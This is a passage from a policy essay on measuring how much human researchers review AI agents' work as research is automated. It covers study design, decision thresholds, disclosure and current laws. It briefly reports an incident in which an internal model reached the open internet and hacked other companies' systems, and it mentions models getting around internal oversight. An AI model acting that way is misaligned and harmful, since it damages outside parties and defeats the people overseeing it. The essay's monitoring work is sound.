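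The list should include changes in what agents may do without approval. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record these permissions as a separate metric, but warn that practice may differ from the written rules. If a company lets agents merge routine changes on their own from 1 June, a fall in checking that month is partly due to the new policy.

The best evidence that an agent caused a shift would come from giving it to some teams before others, in random order. If checking falls from 20% to 15% of working time in the teams that get it first and from 20% to 18% in the teams still waiting, the agent probably accounts for three percentage points of the fall. With 30 panel members in each group, however, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the company would have to pool results from several releases. It may also be unwilling to keep a useful agent from half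 its staff for even a few weeks.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Before each round, a company should write down what result would lead it to act and what it would do. If it sees the results first, it can find a reason why a fall in checking doesn't matter.

The threshold for investigating has to allow for random error. With a panel of 60, the measured change has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the company investigates whenever checking seems to fall by two points, it will have a false alarm in about one of every ten quarters. If it waits for a measured fall of five points, it will miss half of the real five-point falls. A three-point threshold would catch about 90% of real five-point falls and give a false alarm in about 3% of quarters.

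If people spend less time checking agents' work, that should trigger only an investigation, because the agents may have become more reliable. Stronger measures, such as stopping agents from merging high-stakes changes, should depend on whether people still open those changes and catch planted faults.

Some small changes need their own threshold. Chan and colleagues note that AI could take over most research tasks while progress still depends on one human activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last activity could greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics. A fall from 6% to 2% in the share of time people spend choosing questions might therefore matter more than a much larger fall in the share they spend coding.

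### Who should run the study, and who should see the results?

Chan and colleagues list researchers' time among the most feasible starting points for a company that wants to know how automation affects oversight. The same group includes the permission lists and a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions. They suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect data under a standard protocol. Third parties could also estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources, which would give outsiders a rough check on what a company says about its growth.

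An outside research organisation should run the combined study. It would draw the random samples, hold the individual records and have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. The company would supply the logs and pay for the work. This would be slower than an in-house study, but the company couldn't pick the most flattering result.

People need different amounts of detail:

| Who | What they should see |
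|---|---|
| Researchers | Their own records, once the study is over |
| Managers | Pooled results for groups large enough to hide individuals |
| The outside organisation | Individual records without names, and a sample of the original work on company premises |
| Government | Results by team and by how much is at stake, in confidence |
| The public | Company-wide time shares, the share of high-stakes work nobody opened, the share of planted faults people caught, response rates and the full method |

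After the September report came out, a member of the OpenAI team asked readers what other metrics would be useful. The share of high-stakes work that nobody opened would be a good first one.

### What the law requires

Companies don't have to report any of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

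A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could therefore file a summary every quarter without saying how much of its agents' work nobody had read.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, concluded in August 2026 that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. IFP also found that neither law would have required OpenAI to report an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

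Neither European nor Californian rules cover how AI researchers spend their time. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power, and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its California framework and its public summary under the European code.

OpenAI argued in its September report that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, develop the measures. Companies would share their figures with CAISI, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*,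 also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including one on designating independent assessors and one on standards for AI auditors.

Requiring companies to track AI self-improvement wouldn't necessarily produce data on oversight. A company could meet the requirement with benchmark scores and agent running times, which show how fast the work is growing but not whether anyone checks it.

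*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closer. The largest developers would file confidential reports every quarter, and within four business days of any major change in how far they had automated research. The reports would rely mainly on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of agents' outputs that a person examined, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement. Companies would have to publish only summaries about safety and oversight.

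ARI also sets out a test of meaningful oversight. One condition is that agents' work arrives slowly enough, and in small enough volume, for supervisors to assess each action properly. To check this, a regulator would need to know how much time people spent reviewing and how much work they had to cover. The share of outputs examined isn't enough, because a five-second glance counts as an examination.

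IFP agrees that companies should disclose how often people review each type of task, but it opposes requiring this by law. It would mandate disclosure only for matters such as risk management and incidents. However, the share of high-stakes work that nobody opened seems to belong under risk management, since it shows whether a safeguard is in use. There is a reasonable case for requiring companies to publish that figure and leaving detailed time shares voluntary until the methods are better tested.

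Requiring disclosure doesn't make the figures accurate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares such a requirement to a law that made Walmart report its income in a world without auditors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that ARI's plan to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models was still a proposal in late October.

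### The case for a cheaper design

A company could begin with a much smaller study. It could send all 400 researchers the same five-minute survey every quarter and, to validate the survey, have 50 of them answer about 30 randomly timed prompts each during the first quarter. This would take about 170 hours of researchers' time in the first year. The main saving is not having to build a log system or record screens, so the study could begin within weeks.

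An employer could probably expect a good response rate to a short survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, but the rate was far higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. A short survey would also suit a start-up with too few researchers for a panel. A regulator might learn more from the same simple survey at six companies than from an excellent study at one.

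The validation wave measures the error in the survey answers only for the quarter in which it runs. Suppose the 50 people estimate that they spend 30% of their time checking, while their prompts show 20%. A year later, the survey average for the same 50 has fallen to 24%. The true share is now 14% if they still overstate by ten points, 16% if they still overstate by 50%, and unchanged at 20% if they have become better at estimating and overstate by only four points.

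The cheap design is therefore a good start, provided the company budgets for a second validation wave after its next major change of agents. If it can't afford one, it should publish the survey results as researchers' beliefs about how they spend their time, and use its existing review-tool logs to count the high-stakes changes that nobody opened.
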